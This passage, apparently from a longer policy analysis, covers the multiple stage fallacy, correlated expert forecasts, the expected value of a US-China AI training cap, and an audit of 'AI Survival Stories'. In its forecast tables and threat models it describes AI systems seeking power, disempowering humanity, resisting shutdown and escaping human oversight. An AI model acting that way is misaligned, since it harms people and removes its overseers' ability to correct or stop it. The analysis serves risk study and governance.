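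*A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, from the complex-systems research institute NECSI, blames Silver's assumption that the stages were independent, and adds that every candidate faced difficulties. This suggests checking whether the candidates' probabilities add up to 100%, since one of them had to win. Seventeen ran, and if each had had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages, the total would have been only 27%.

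The defence of multiplying is that the rule itself is exact. For any events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

and the same holds for any number of stages. If the product is wrong, at least one of the numbers in it is wrong, or the outcome can happen without all of the stages. Yudkowsky goes further and advises people never to reason this way, but a forecaster who refuses to list the stages can easily overlook one. Carlsmith makes this point too: squeezing an argument into a few premises, or forecasting the conclusion directly, may hide how many things have to go right.

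Yudkowsky named an estimate by Jeff Kaufman as an especially bad case. Kaufman had multiplied about thirty probabilities to find the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. He replied that his probabilities were conditional, that he had left out other routes because they seemed much less likely, and that he wanted to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. A commenter found a weakness in his defence. Kaufman's figures gave only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, it would probably be for a reason that also improved nearly all of the later chances, such as cryonics having become popular and well funded, and such effects are hard to trace through thirty numbers.

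A more recent dispute concerns the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog divided the argument for AI catastrophe into five stages and arrived at a 2.6% risk. He said he had explicitly conditioned each stage on the earlier ones. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered that intending to do this does not prevent the error, and objected to taking a general "outside view" of each step. A vague sense of uncertainty tends to produce middling probabilities, which make the result too small when many of them are multiplied together.

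The case for multiplying is stronger for treaty adoption than for most of these examples. A training cap between two states cannot bind both unless both consent, so adoption is a necessary step. But the danger of conditioning the later factors poorly on adoption is just as great, because no one has ever observed the governments that would sign such a cap.

### Evidence from forecasts of AI risk

Carlsmith's report is the best available test of how people handle a long product of probabilities, because many others have estimated probabilities for the same six stages. *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2021) collects a dozen reviews of a draft, most of them with probabilities. In 2023 Carlsmith added the views of 21 superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records.

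| Stage, given the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Building AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands power is feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Some of these systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 25% |
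| They permanently disempower nearly everyone | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters gave a probability of 1% when asked for an overall figure, five times the product of their probabilities for the individual stages, according to Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. This looks like the multiple stage fallacy, but some of the gap may arise because the figure for each stage is a median, and different people can supply the median at different stages. The product of those medians need not equal the median of the products calculated from each person's answers.

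Bates's survey found a smaller gap. The average respondent put the risk at 23.2% when asked directly, against 18.7% from multiplying the stages. Among the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. If the direct answers were right, splitting the question into stages lowered the estimate by a fifth to a quarter, which is small compared with most of the uncertainties in a treaty estimate.

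*Multiple stages of fallacy*, a post from June 2023, looked for the cause in how the reviewers' answers varied. It found a positive correlation in 13 of the 15 possible pairs of the six stages, meaning that reviewers who gave a high probability at one stage tended to give high probabilities at the others. If each correlation were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance of a result this lopsided would be only 0.4%. But the pairs overlap, so they are not independent, and according to the post that calculation deserves almost no trust. The post also had to spread three answers from one reviewer, Soares, over the six stages, which builds in some correlation. The superforecasters do not fit the pattern, since their probabilities were higher than Carlsmith's at the first three stages and lower at the last three.

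These correlations show how people disagree, not how events in the world are connected. They still matter to anyone who combines several people's estimates. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, used a shorter version of the argument with three stages:

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65% | 35% | 20% | 5% |
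| Soares | 85% | 95% | 95% | 77% |
| Average | 75% | 65% | 57.5% | 41% |

Someone who thinks Soares and Carlsmith are equally likely to be right should put the risk at 41%. Averaging their answers at each stage and then multiplying gives only 28%. That calculation includes combinations of Soares's answer at one stage with Carlsmith's at another, even though each person's view of AI shapes all three of his answers. Bates's random combinations have the same flaw, and Bates concedes that the method is "incredibly brittle" when the factors are correlated.

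A treaty estimate that draws on several experts should therefore multiply each expert's links first and average the results afterwards.

### The same error with alternatives

An estimator can make an outcome look too likely by listing alternative routes to it and adding up their probabilities. Suppose a campaigner names six routes to a binding limit on AI training, including a treaty, an executive agreement and matching national laws, and gives each a 10% chance. Adding these gives 60%, but that counts cases where several routes succeed more than once. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%.

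If every route needs the same political will, the chance that at least one works is much lower. Suppose there is a 20% chance that political will is high. If it is, each of the six routes independently has a 50% chance of working; if it isn't, none works. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is now 0.2 × (1 − 0.5⁶), or just under 20%. Adding more routes cannot raise it above 20%, just as adding detection methods helps little when they all fail together.

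Multiplying many probabilities can also make a danger look too large. Harms imagines someone who puts humanity's chance of surviving superintelligence at 99% for each year because it sounds reasonable. Over a hundred years, that gives a 63% chance of extinction. The same could happen to an estimate of how long a treaty lasts. Replacing the earlier 5% yearly chance of collapse with a 1% monthly chance over 120 months would cut L from 60% to 30%.

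### Checking an estimate

The simplest check is to estimate the whole result directly, preferably before multiplying anything. For the training cap, multiplying the links for signature and entry into force gave a 1.4% chance that a binding cap is in force by the end of 2029. Someone whose direct estimate was 5% should look for a link whose probability is too low, or for a requirement that the direct estimate overlooked. Averaging the two figures without finding the reason for the gap would leave the mistake in place.

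Merging and rewording the links can expose estimates that depend on how the question is asked. Carlsmith regrouped his six premises into three, and also restated them as the chance that things go well. He made all the versions agree at about 5%, but thought the exercise did little to remove bias because he was already used to thinking in six steps. It would be better to ask a colleague who has not seen the original links. For the training cap, that colleague could estimate adoption as one number, or estimate the chance that the Senate blocks the cap rather than approves it.

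The estimator should also consider how each condition came about. Before estimating ratification, for example, it helps to write down why the two governments signed. In the earlier example of a warning event, nearly nine tenths of the chance of signature came from futures with a severe accident. The estimator should therefore mostly picture a Senate voting after such an accident, and should consider a higher value of e than the record of treaties signed in calmer times would suggest.

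If the links still seem to share a cause, a small table like the one for political will shows whether that cause changes the estimate much. Two or three scenarios are usually enough. The estimator fills in every link for each scenario, multiplies along each row, and takes the weighted average of the products. A simulation should also draw the scenario first and then the links within it, because drawing every link separately would remove the connection between them.

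The probabilities of all the outcomes have to add up to 100%. For the training cap, the outcomes might be no agreement, a non-binding statement, a binding cap that collapses and a binding cap that holds. An estimator who works out each probability separately by multiplying cautious numbers may find that the total is only 60%. In deciding where the missing 40% belongs, the estimator often finds which factor was too low.

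## A complete estimate for a US-China training cap

A first pass with round numbers shows how the pieces fit together. Suppose there is a 15% chance that the United States and China sign the training cap, a 75% chance that it then enters into force, and an 80% chance that it then holds training below the limit. Suppose also that a cap that holds removes 40% of baseline risk. With these illustrative values, the expected reduction is

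0.15 × 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.036

or 3.6% of baseline risk. If baseline risk is 10%, the cap lowers it by 0.36 percentage points, to 9.64%.

Given the earlier judgements about how much good or harm each possible future does, the formula then adds 0.09% of baseline risk for N and subtracts 0.35% for H, which leaves 3.3%.

Each of the four numbers in the first pass looks reasonable by itself, but they don't describe the same treaty. The 0.15 is close to Metaculus's forecast for any treaty that controls or monitors AI, but only a strict treaty could remove 40% of the risk. The first pass therefore assumes a treaty as easy to sign as a monitoring agreement and as restrictive as a ban. The 0.75 is close to the record of arms treaties with no deadline, and the 0.8 leaves out the chance that a government openly quits.

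### The same calculation with the evidence

The starting values from the earlier sections all refer to the cap as defined, with its 2029 deadline.

| Link | Value | Defensible range | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature, s | 0.04 | 0.01–0.1 | Soft: a forecast for looser agreements, cut to a third by judgement |
| Entry into force, e | 0.35 | 0.15–0.7 | The firmest: nine past treaties, though none with China |
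| Cap holds, K | 0.46 | 0.21–0.77 | Mixed: a usable record on cheating and collapse, very little on responses |
| Effectiveness, E | 0.31 | 0.1–0.6 | Soft: no country has ever halted AI training |
| Outside benefits, N | 0.06% of B | 0–0.3% | A guess |
| Added risk, H | 0.1% of B | 0.02–0.4% | A guess |

In the central case, the product is 0.04 × 0.35 × 0.46 × 0.31 = 0.0020, or 0.2% of baseline risk. Adding N and subtracting H leaves 0.16%. If baseline risk is 10%, the cap lowers it by 0.016 percentage points, about one chance in 6,000.

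The product is 18 times smaller than in the first pass, although no single value fell by more than a factor of four. Even with every link at the top of its range, the product would be 3.2%, so the evidence does not support 3.6% for this treaty.

Recent diplomacy gives no reason to raise s. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the two leaders agreed in November to keep humans involved in major military decisions, but neither government has explained how this would work. Some Americans want the new dialogue to produce limits. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official quoted by Brookings, would accept "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities" in return for constraints on China's, but a ban on models that companies already sell would go much further.

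The 10% for baseline risk is only a convenient assumption. In 2025, 140 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 2% chance that humans would be extinct five years after artificial general intelligence arrives. Extinction is a much stricter outcome than the death of a tenth of humanity, so B should be higher than 2%, but nobody knows by how much. It is therefore best to give the result first as a share of baseline risk, so that readers can multiply it by their own B.

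### A racing world and a frightened world

Setting every link to its lowest value gives a reduction of 0.003% of baseline risk, a thousandth of what the highest values give. Neither extreme is plausible, because some of the things that make a treaty easier to get also make it less effective. Two coherent scenarios give a more useful range, though their inputs are judgements.

In the racing world, no serious accident happens before 2030, and both governments think the winner will gain a lasting advantage. They probably never sign a treaty. If they do, they sign late and reluctantly, and at least one of them is tempted to cheat. AI systems take over much of the research, so the cap erodes quickly (m = 0.15, u = 0.2). But existing models have proved fairly harmless, so more of the danger comes from the larger models that the cap forbids (f = 0.75).

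In the frightened world, an AI system causes a disaster in 2027 or 2028. Governments are much more likely to sign, ratify quickly and comply, and they spend more on safety research (u = 0.4). But the disaster also shows that existing models are dangerous, and the cap leaves them in use, so f falls to 0.5. s is still only 0.2. In 2025, 34 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 78% chance that the policy response would be insufficient if AI killed more than a million people before 2050.

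| | Racing world | Central case | Frightened world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk, B | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| Signature, s | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Entry into force, e | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.6 |
| Lasts the decade, L | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Attempt to cheat, v | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Timely detection, d | 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Effective response, r | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Cap holds, K | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
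| Effectiveness, E | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Product, as a share of B | 0.009% | 0.20% | 2.2% |
| After adding N and subtracting H | −0.003% | 0.16% | 1.9% |
| In percentage points | −0.0003 | 0.016 | 0.28 |

In the racing world, whether the cap helps or harms depends on the guesses for N and H, but the effect is negligible either way. In the frightened world, the effect is about 17 times as large as in the central case, even though effectiveness is slightly lower.

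If the frightened world has a one in ten chance of happening, it adds 0.1 × 0.28 = 0.028 points to the expected reduction, more than the entire central case. The central case is too low because it ignores that a disaster would raise most of the links together. Accepting the one in ten chance raises the estimate from 0.016 to about 0.03 points.

### Before signature and once in force

A treaty's expected value rises as it passes each step. These figures leave out N and H:

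| Stage | First pass | Central case |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has signed | 3.6% of baseline risk | 0.2% |
| Both governments have signed | 24% | 5% |
| The cap is in force | 32% | 14% |

People often confuse the first and last rows. A supporter of the cap might say it would remove 32% of the risk, and a sceptic might answer that the true figure is 3.6%. Both could be using the first-pass numbers correctly, because the supporter is describing a cap already in force and the sceptic is describing a proposal that will probably never take effect.

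Someone deciding whether to work for the cap needs the figure for a cap in force, multiplied by the change that the work would make in the chance of adoption:

benefit = B × (change in A) × K × E

Suppose a campaign raises the chance of adoption from 1.4% to 1.5% (an invented effect). With the central values, the campaign removes 0.001 × 0.14 = 0.014% of baseline risk. The side effects of a cap in force reduce this to 0.011%. If baseline risk is 10%, the campaign lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 11 in a million. The catastrophe would kill at least 800 million people, so the campaign would prevent or postpone about 9,000 deaths on average. The figure is about 4,000 if we count only the risk that safety work removes and exclude catastrophes that are merely postponed until after 2039.

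Multiplying the campaign's effect by 0.2%, the estimate for a proposal nobody has signed, would count the chance of adoption twice and make the campaign look about 70 times less valuable than it is. Crediting the campaign with the full 14% would overstate its value by a much larger factor.

The campaign's effect also depends on which step it targets. Raising the chance of signature by one percentage point raises the chance of adoption by 0.35 points, because most signed caps would miss the deadline. Once both governments have signed, raising the chance of ratification from 35% to 45% would remove 1.4% of baseline risk, a hundred times as much as the campaign above. A group that expects a sudden opening might therefore do more good by preparing for a ratification fight than by spending everything on getting a signature.

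### An audit of "AI Survival Stories"

The same method can test someone else's published estimate. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne estimate the chance that AI destroys humanity, and treat a ban on dangerous AI as one of four ways to survive. The other three are scientific barriers that keep AI from becoming powerful enough, alignment (powerful AI has goals that do not lead it to destroy humanity), and oversight (people can reliably detect and disable any AI that would destroy humanity). Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so they multiply the four chances of failure.

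They illustrate this with five imaginary people. The middle columns show the chance each person gives to each way of surviving, assuming the earlier ones have failed.

| | Scientific barriers | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6% |
| Alignment fan | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 22% |
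| Ban fan | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 48% |
| Pessimist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 66% |

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, for example at least 5%, and that only unreasonable confidence could bring it much lower. But a 5% risk corresponds to giving each way of surviving a 53% chance, which is close to even odds, and giving each 60% lowers the risk to 2.6%. Their arguments count much more against the strong optimist's 90% than against 60%. Svarc, in a commentary on the paper, also asks what the "significant challenge" to each way of surviving has to show.

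The paper's arithmetic has three slips, none of which affects the five results above. If each way of surviving has between a 5% and a 25% chance, the risk is between 32% and 81%, but the paper gives the lower end as 24%, which is what five layers of protection would produce. The paper also says the strong optimist thinks survival is 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does, but that is the ratio between their chances of destruction, and their chances of survival differ only by a factor of three. The table's caption multiplies the chances of success where it should multiply the chances of failure.

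The paper's figures cover the next few thousand years and count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as destruction, so they are unsuitable as the baseline risk for 2030–2039. They also already account for the chance of a ban. Without a ban, the ban fan's 48% would be 68%.

In this model, a ban removes a share of the risk equal to its chance of working, so even the pessimist's 10% is fifty times the 0.2% for the training cap. The figures are compatible because the 10% covers any ban adopted at any time. But the 10% also combines adoption, compliance and effectiveness in a single number, and the ban has to last. To have a 30% chance of surviving a thousand years, a ban must have a yearly chance of collapse of about 0.12%, compared with the 5% used for the training cap. Humanity might restore a ban after it collapsed, but the paper doesn't separately estimate the chance of this.

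**Dependence.** The paper correctly makes each chance conditional on the earlier failures, but its numbers may not reflect that condition. The moderate optimist gives oversight a 50% chance even after a ban and alignment have both failed, though those failures should make oversight less likely to work. The paper says the challenges to the four stories are structurally independent, but also concedes that conflict between humans and AI would make both alignment and oversight harder.

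Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable, and that each protection works 80% of the time in a favourable world and 20% of the time in an unfavourable one. Each protection then has a 50% chance of working overall. But once the first has failed, the second has only a 32% chance, and the chance that all four fail is 21%, compared with 6% if they were independent. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, also argues that the relationships between the layers make the risk higher than it first appears. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) raises the problem of shared failures for technical safety methods, which companies such as OpenAI also use in layers. A shared cause therefore raises the risk here, even though it makes it more likely that every link in a treaty succeeds.

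**Missing routes.** Dung points out that humanity might survive in some way that is not on the list, for instance because many powerful AI systems hold each other in check. The method would then overstate the risk. Estimates like Carlsmith's may overlook routes to disaster and so understate the risk. Dung suggests using the first method as an upper bound and the second as a lower bound, and suspecting an error if the lower bound exceeds the upper. In their December 2025 replies, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound but doubt that it is far too high. It is an upper bound only if the conditional chances are right. In the example above, the moderate optimist's 6% would be far too low.

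**The objections to bans.** The paper gives three reasons to doubt that a ban will happen. People do not agree that AI threatens humanity. Governments and companies are strongly tempted to build it, and will find it harder to stop once the economy depends on it. Each country gains from racing ahead while the whole world shares the danger. In the training cap's terms, all three reasons lower s, and the third also raises v. Growing dependence on AI would also lower L. The paper does not connect these reasons to particular numbers, so a reader cannot tell why the pessimist gives a ban 10% and the ban fan 30%.

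The first objection has weakened. The paper quotes a 2024 interview in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said there was no clear and present danger, but by September 2026 the danger was on the agenda of a Trump-Xi summit. The objection about racing remains strong. When two other philosophers, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, suggested that unrest over lost jobs might produce a ban, Cappelen and colleagues answered that unrest does not cross borders, so angry workers in the United States have little influence on Chinese policy.

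Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is one of the most plausible routes to a ban. It would have to be large, clearly caused by AI, and hard to blame on a fault that engineers could fix. Disasters held back airships and nuclear reactors, but cars kill more than a million people a year and remain legal. They warn that preventing accidents could make a ban less likely, and suggest that safety advocates prepare to use any accident that happens. Vredenburgh objects that some dangers build up gradually, as they did in the banking system before the financial crisis, and may cause no accident that serves as a warning. She adds that a regulator who kept safety rules loose in the hope of a useful accident would be using its victims as a means to an end. The reply is that nobody should cause accidents, but safety advocates should be ready to act on them.

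The paper's structure is sound, but its numbers are illustrations and can't be used to estimate the value of a particular treaty. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that the risk given a particular strategy may be more useful for decisions than the overall risk.

### A checklist

1. Has the author fixed the treaty's text, the catastrophe, the period and what happens without the treaty?
2. Do all the numbers refer to that treaty, or does the chance of signature belong to a looser one?
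3. Does each probability assume that the earlier steps have happened, and does the author describe the governments that got that far?
4. Could a single cause, such as a disaster, change several of the numbers together?
5. Could the same result come about by a route that is not on the list?
6. Has the author subtracted the risk that the treaty adds?
7. Does the result describe a proposal, a signed treaty or a treaty in force?
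8. Do the numbers give the stated result when someone else multiplies them?

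## Finding which link decides the result

A treaty's "weakest link" can mean the link that lowers the estimate most, the one that makes it most uncertain, the one most worth improving, or the one most worth learning about. For the training cap, these are different links.

### What lowers the estimate most

The central case multiplies 0.04, 0.35, 0.46 and 0.31 to get 0.2% of baseline risk. Going from 100% to 0.2% takes about nine halvings. The 4% chance of signature accounts for 4.6 of them, effectiveness for 1.7, entry into force for 1.5 and the chance that the cap holds for 1.1. These counts are base-2 logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, so each link has a definite share of the total shortfall.

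The shares change as the treaty advances, because a step that has already succeeded no longer lowers anything:

| Link | Nobody has signed | Both have signed | Cap in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature, s | 52% | – | – |
| Entry into force, e | 17% | 35% | – |
| Cap holds, K | 12% | 26% | 40% |
| Effectiveness, E | 19% | 39% | 60% |

In the first pass, which used round numbers, signature had an even larger share at 57%, followed by effectiveness at 28%, entry into force at 9% and compliance with detection at 7%. In both versions, the largest obstacle is signature for a treaty nobody has signed and effectiveness for one in force.

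Each link's share also depends on how the estimator divides the chain. Merging signature and entry into force into a single adoption link gives it 69% of the central shortfall. Splitting K gives 8% to open collapse and 4% to successful cheating.

### What makes the estimate uncertain

A link can have a very low value without adding much uncertainty, if that value is well known. The uncertainty it adds depends on the ratio between the top and bottom of its plausible range. If the links' errors are independent, each link's share of the uncertainty is proportional to the square of the logarithm of that ratio.

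| Link | Defensible range | Top ÷ bottom | Share of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | 0.01–0.1 | 10 | 42% |
| Effectiveness | 0.1–0.6 | 6 | 26% |
| Entry into force | 0.15–0.7 | 4.7 | 19% |
| Cap holds | 0.21–0.77 | 3.7 | 13% |

Given these ranges, the highest estimate of the product is about 35 times the lowest. Knowing s exactly would reduce that ratio to 15, compared with 27 for knowing K exactly.

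Suppose private talks with both governments narrowed s to between 3% and 5% (an invented result). Signature would still account for about half the shortfall, but its share of the uncertainty would drop to 3%. Effectiveness, which is about eight times as high as s, would account for 43% of the uncertainty.

Signature's first place in the table depends on how the ranges were calculated. The range for K comes from setting all of its inputs to their extremes at once, while the range for E leaves out such combinations. Calculating E's range the same way would widen it to 0.06–0.75 and make E the largest source of uncertainty. Shared causes also complicate the ranking, since a disaster would change several links at once.

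Examining the inputs within each link is often more useful. The table below shows how the result changes when one input moves across its range and the others stay at their central values.

| Input | Range | Highest result ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Share of risk from systems only a forbidden run could produce, f | 0.3–0.85 | 2.8 |
| Share of that risk the cap delays past 2039, m | 0.1–0.7 | 2.1 |
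| Cap lasts the decade, L | 0.4–0.8 | 2.0 |
| Share of remaining risk that safety work removes, u | 0.1–0.6 | 1.9 |
| Serious attempt to cheat, v | 0.1–0.5 | 1.5 |
| Effective response, r | 0.15–0.7 | 1.13 |
| Timely detection, d | 0.3–0.8 | 1.08 |

Detection comes last because it helps only when someone cheats and the response works. The table understates detection's importance, though, because it holds v fixed and so leaves out deterrence.

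### What is worth improving

In a pure product, a 10% relative gain in any link raises the result by 10%, whether s rises from 0.04 to 0.044 or K rises from 0.46 to 0.506. The best link to fund therefore depends on how much each gain costs and how far the link can still rise, not on which link is lowest. The chance of signature, s, could in principle rise 25-fold, but K can only slightly more than double. Perfect detection alone would raise K by about 7% if v and r stayed the same.

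Consider a funder who can pay either for better detection or for a campaign to build political support. All of the effects below are invented:

| | Better detection | Political campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | d rises from 0.57 to 0.75: result up 3% | s rises from 4% to 4.4%: result up 10% |
| With deterrence | v also falls from 0.3 to 0.25: up 7% | – |
| With effects on other links | s also rises from 4% to 4.5%: up 21% | e and K also rise by a twentieth each: up 21% |

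The campaign has a much larger direct effect than better detection. But once deterrence is included, better detection only needs to raise the chance of signature from 4% to 4.1% to match the campaign's direct effect of 10%.

Such an effect is plausible. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that reliable checks on what chips are doing would let permitted work continue, which makes a treaty less burdensome and so easier to adopt. The effect can also go the other way. If the improvement consists of more intrusive inspections and s falls from 4% to 3.6%, the result is 3% lower than before. Tools that reveal little beyond compliance are therefore a better investment than tools that only detect more.

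The campaign's side effects are just as uncertain, because they depend on whether it changes leaders' minds or only puts pressure on them.

Improving effectiveness offers a larger gain but is politically harder. Adding research limits that raise m from 0.3 to 0.8 would increase E by about two thirds. If e and K stayed the same, the stricter treaty would be better as long as s was at least 2.4%.

K probably would not stay the same, because research is hard to inspect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help. Some have long precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and a similar arrangement could put auditors inside AI companies. The American securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion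 since 2010. Other measures are not ready, such as using an AI system to screen a company's code for forbidden research. The system would have to resist manipulation, and inspectors would need proof that it had scanned all the code.

Secret state projects would remain the hardest to catch, but Scher expects a legal ban to cut total effort on frontier AI research to 1–10% of its earlier level, because most people and investors avoid illegal work. He calls the figure speculative, but if it is even roughly right, the ban itself would deter much of the research that inspectors could not catch.

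The formula also includes H, the risk the treaty adds, which is not one of the links. In the central case H is half as large as the product, so halving it would help as much as raising any one link by a quarter. That might require only better rules for handling a collapse.

### What is worth learning

A piece of information is valuable if it is likely to change a forecast substantially. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to measure this for AI risk. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked each person which events by a given date would most change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The team turned the answers into 75 precisely worded questions, and eight superforecasters made forecasts on them.

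For each question, a forecaster gives the chance of the event, P(c), and the chance of extinction if it happens, P(U | c). The chance of extinction if it does not happen follows from these two and the forecaster's overall estimate, P(U). The value of information is the average size of the change:

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U | not c), P(U))

D measures how far apart two probabilities are:

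D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Dividing by the highest value possible for that forecaster gives the share of the uncertainty about extinction that the answer would remove on average.

One superforecaster put the risk of extinction at 0.1%. The forecaster gave a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections or the like, and said this would raise the risk to 10%. Futures where the event happens therefore account for half of the forecaster's total risk (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%). The question scores 25% of the maximum, even though the event is very unlikely.

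The average scores were much lower:

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050, and the response barely reduces the risk of a repeat | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of money, voting or travel by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Developers try to shut down an expensive AI that seeks power by 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| No AI by 2070 is both highly capable and aligned | 0.37% | 14.71% |
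| Any American government limits computing capacity by 2050 | 0.13% | Not asked |

Among questions about events by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting websites (p = 0.025). The ranking of individual questions is much weaker evidence, because a single respondent produced most of the score for each of the top two. The expert column comes from a separate group of 11, and only four to six of them answered each question.

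The superforecasters were also inconsistent. About two months earlier, they had given one-minute answers to most of the same questions, and for events by 2030 their earlier and later scores had a correlation close to zero. For example, everyone who rated a question about AI revenue in the quick round gave it a score of zero, but it ranked second among the 2030 questions in the longer round.

The last row of the table doesn't count against a training cap. A single town's limit on computer hardware would meet the question's conditions. A national limit might reduce the risk but also be a sign that the danger had grown, and the two effects could cancel in a forecast. The score measures how much the news would change someone's mind, not how much the policy would help. Two questions closer to a treaty, one on an AI oversight body that includes the United States and China and one on low cooperation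 between them, did not get past the quick round.

The same method works for a single link. In the earlier invented example, a severe warning event had a 40% chance of happening, and the chance of signature was 20% with it and 2% without it. Learning whether the event will happen would remove 16% of the uncertainty about signature. Suppose joint American and Chinese tests of monitoring equipment have a 10% chance of taking place and would raise the chance of signature to 30%. News that the tests will happen would change the forecast more than news of the warning event, but learning whether they will happen would remove only 7% of the uncertainty, because they are unlikely.

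A funder needs a stricter standard, because information is useful to it only if it could change a decision. Suppose better detection is equally likely to raise the result by 21% or, if it discourages governments from joining, to lower it by 3%. Its average effect is a 9% gain, so the funder should choose the campaign, which directly raises the result by 10%. If the funder could find out beforehand which effect detection would have, it could choose detection in the first case and the campaign in the second, for an average gain of 0.5 × 21 + 0.5 × 10 = 15.5%. The information would therefore add 5.5 percentage points, more than half the gain from the campaign itself.

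A better estimate of s, the chance of signature, would not help this funder choose between the two projects. Each project multiplies the same s by some factor, so the same project is better whether s is 1% or 10%. The most uncertain link can therefore be the least useful one to study. Talking to Chinese and American officials about which inspections they could accept would help much more.

### Three views of the weakest link

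Scher and colleagues think that their draft would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that governments lack the political will. MIRI's governance team says the same of verification, which it calls "more blocked on political will rather than physical impossibility, at least for now". It reasons that leaders who feared extinction would accept invasive inspections and spend billions on improving them.

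This view requires the later links to rise sharply once leaders are worried, and a treaty that limits research. With the frightened world's values for e and K, and an E of 0.52, signature at 4% would account for two thirds of the shortfall. But political will cannot solve every problem. MIRI concedes that it cannot yet precisely define the research a treaty should forbid. A reader also asked how governments would stop a drug cartel that bought chips and hired researchers. The reply was that governments would use the same methods as they do against the spread of other dangerous weapons, such as cracking down on smuggling, and that few people have the necessary skills.

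Koopmanschap and Barten write that finding hidden computing capacity "determines whether verification succeeds". They take the treaty as given and leave out what happens after a violation is found, so their claim covers only part of K. Detection has a large effect on the whole estimate only if it deters violations. If raising d from 0.3 to 0.8 also cut v from 0.5 to 0.1, K would rise by two thirds, compared with 8% when v stays at 0.3. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that research should not necessarily concentrate on hidden capacity, because progress may be easier on other parts of verification.

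Critics of compute limits see the problem in E, partly because a training cap does not limit the computation used to run models. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that a rule identifying dangerous use by the amount of computation would also become less effective over time, since the amount needed keeps falling. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model, typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in the original training. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, that is below the 10²³ FLOP the cap allows for further training.

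Before signature, effectiveness would be the largest obstacle only if E were below 0.04, which is lower than even the most pessimistic combination of inputs gives. For a cap already in force, effectiveness is the largest obstacle at the central values. The critics' objection can also support a broader treaty. Barnett, for example, concluded that governments would probably need to combine compute caps with other measures, such as legal restrictions.

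The three views also depend on timing. Barnett warns that if a single consumer graphics chip could one day train a catastrophically dangerous model, controlling compute would probably become infeasible. If political will arrived after that point, states could still sign a treaty, but E and d would both be close to zero.
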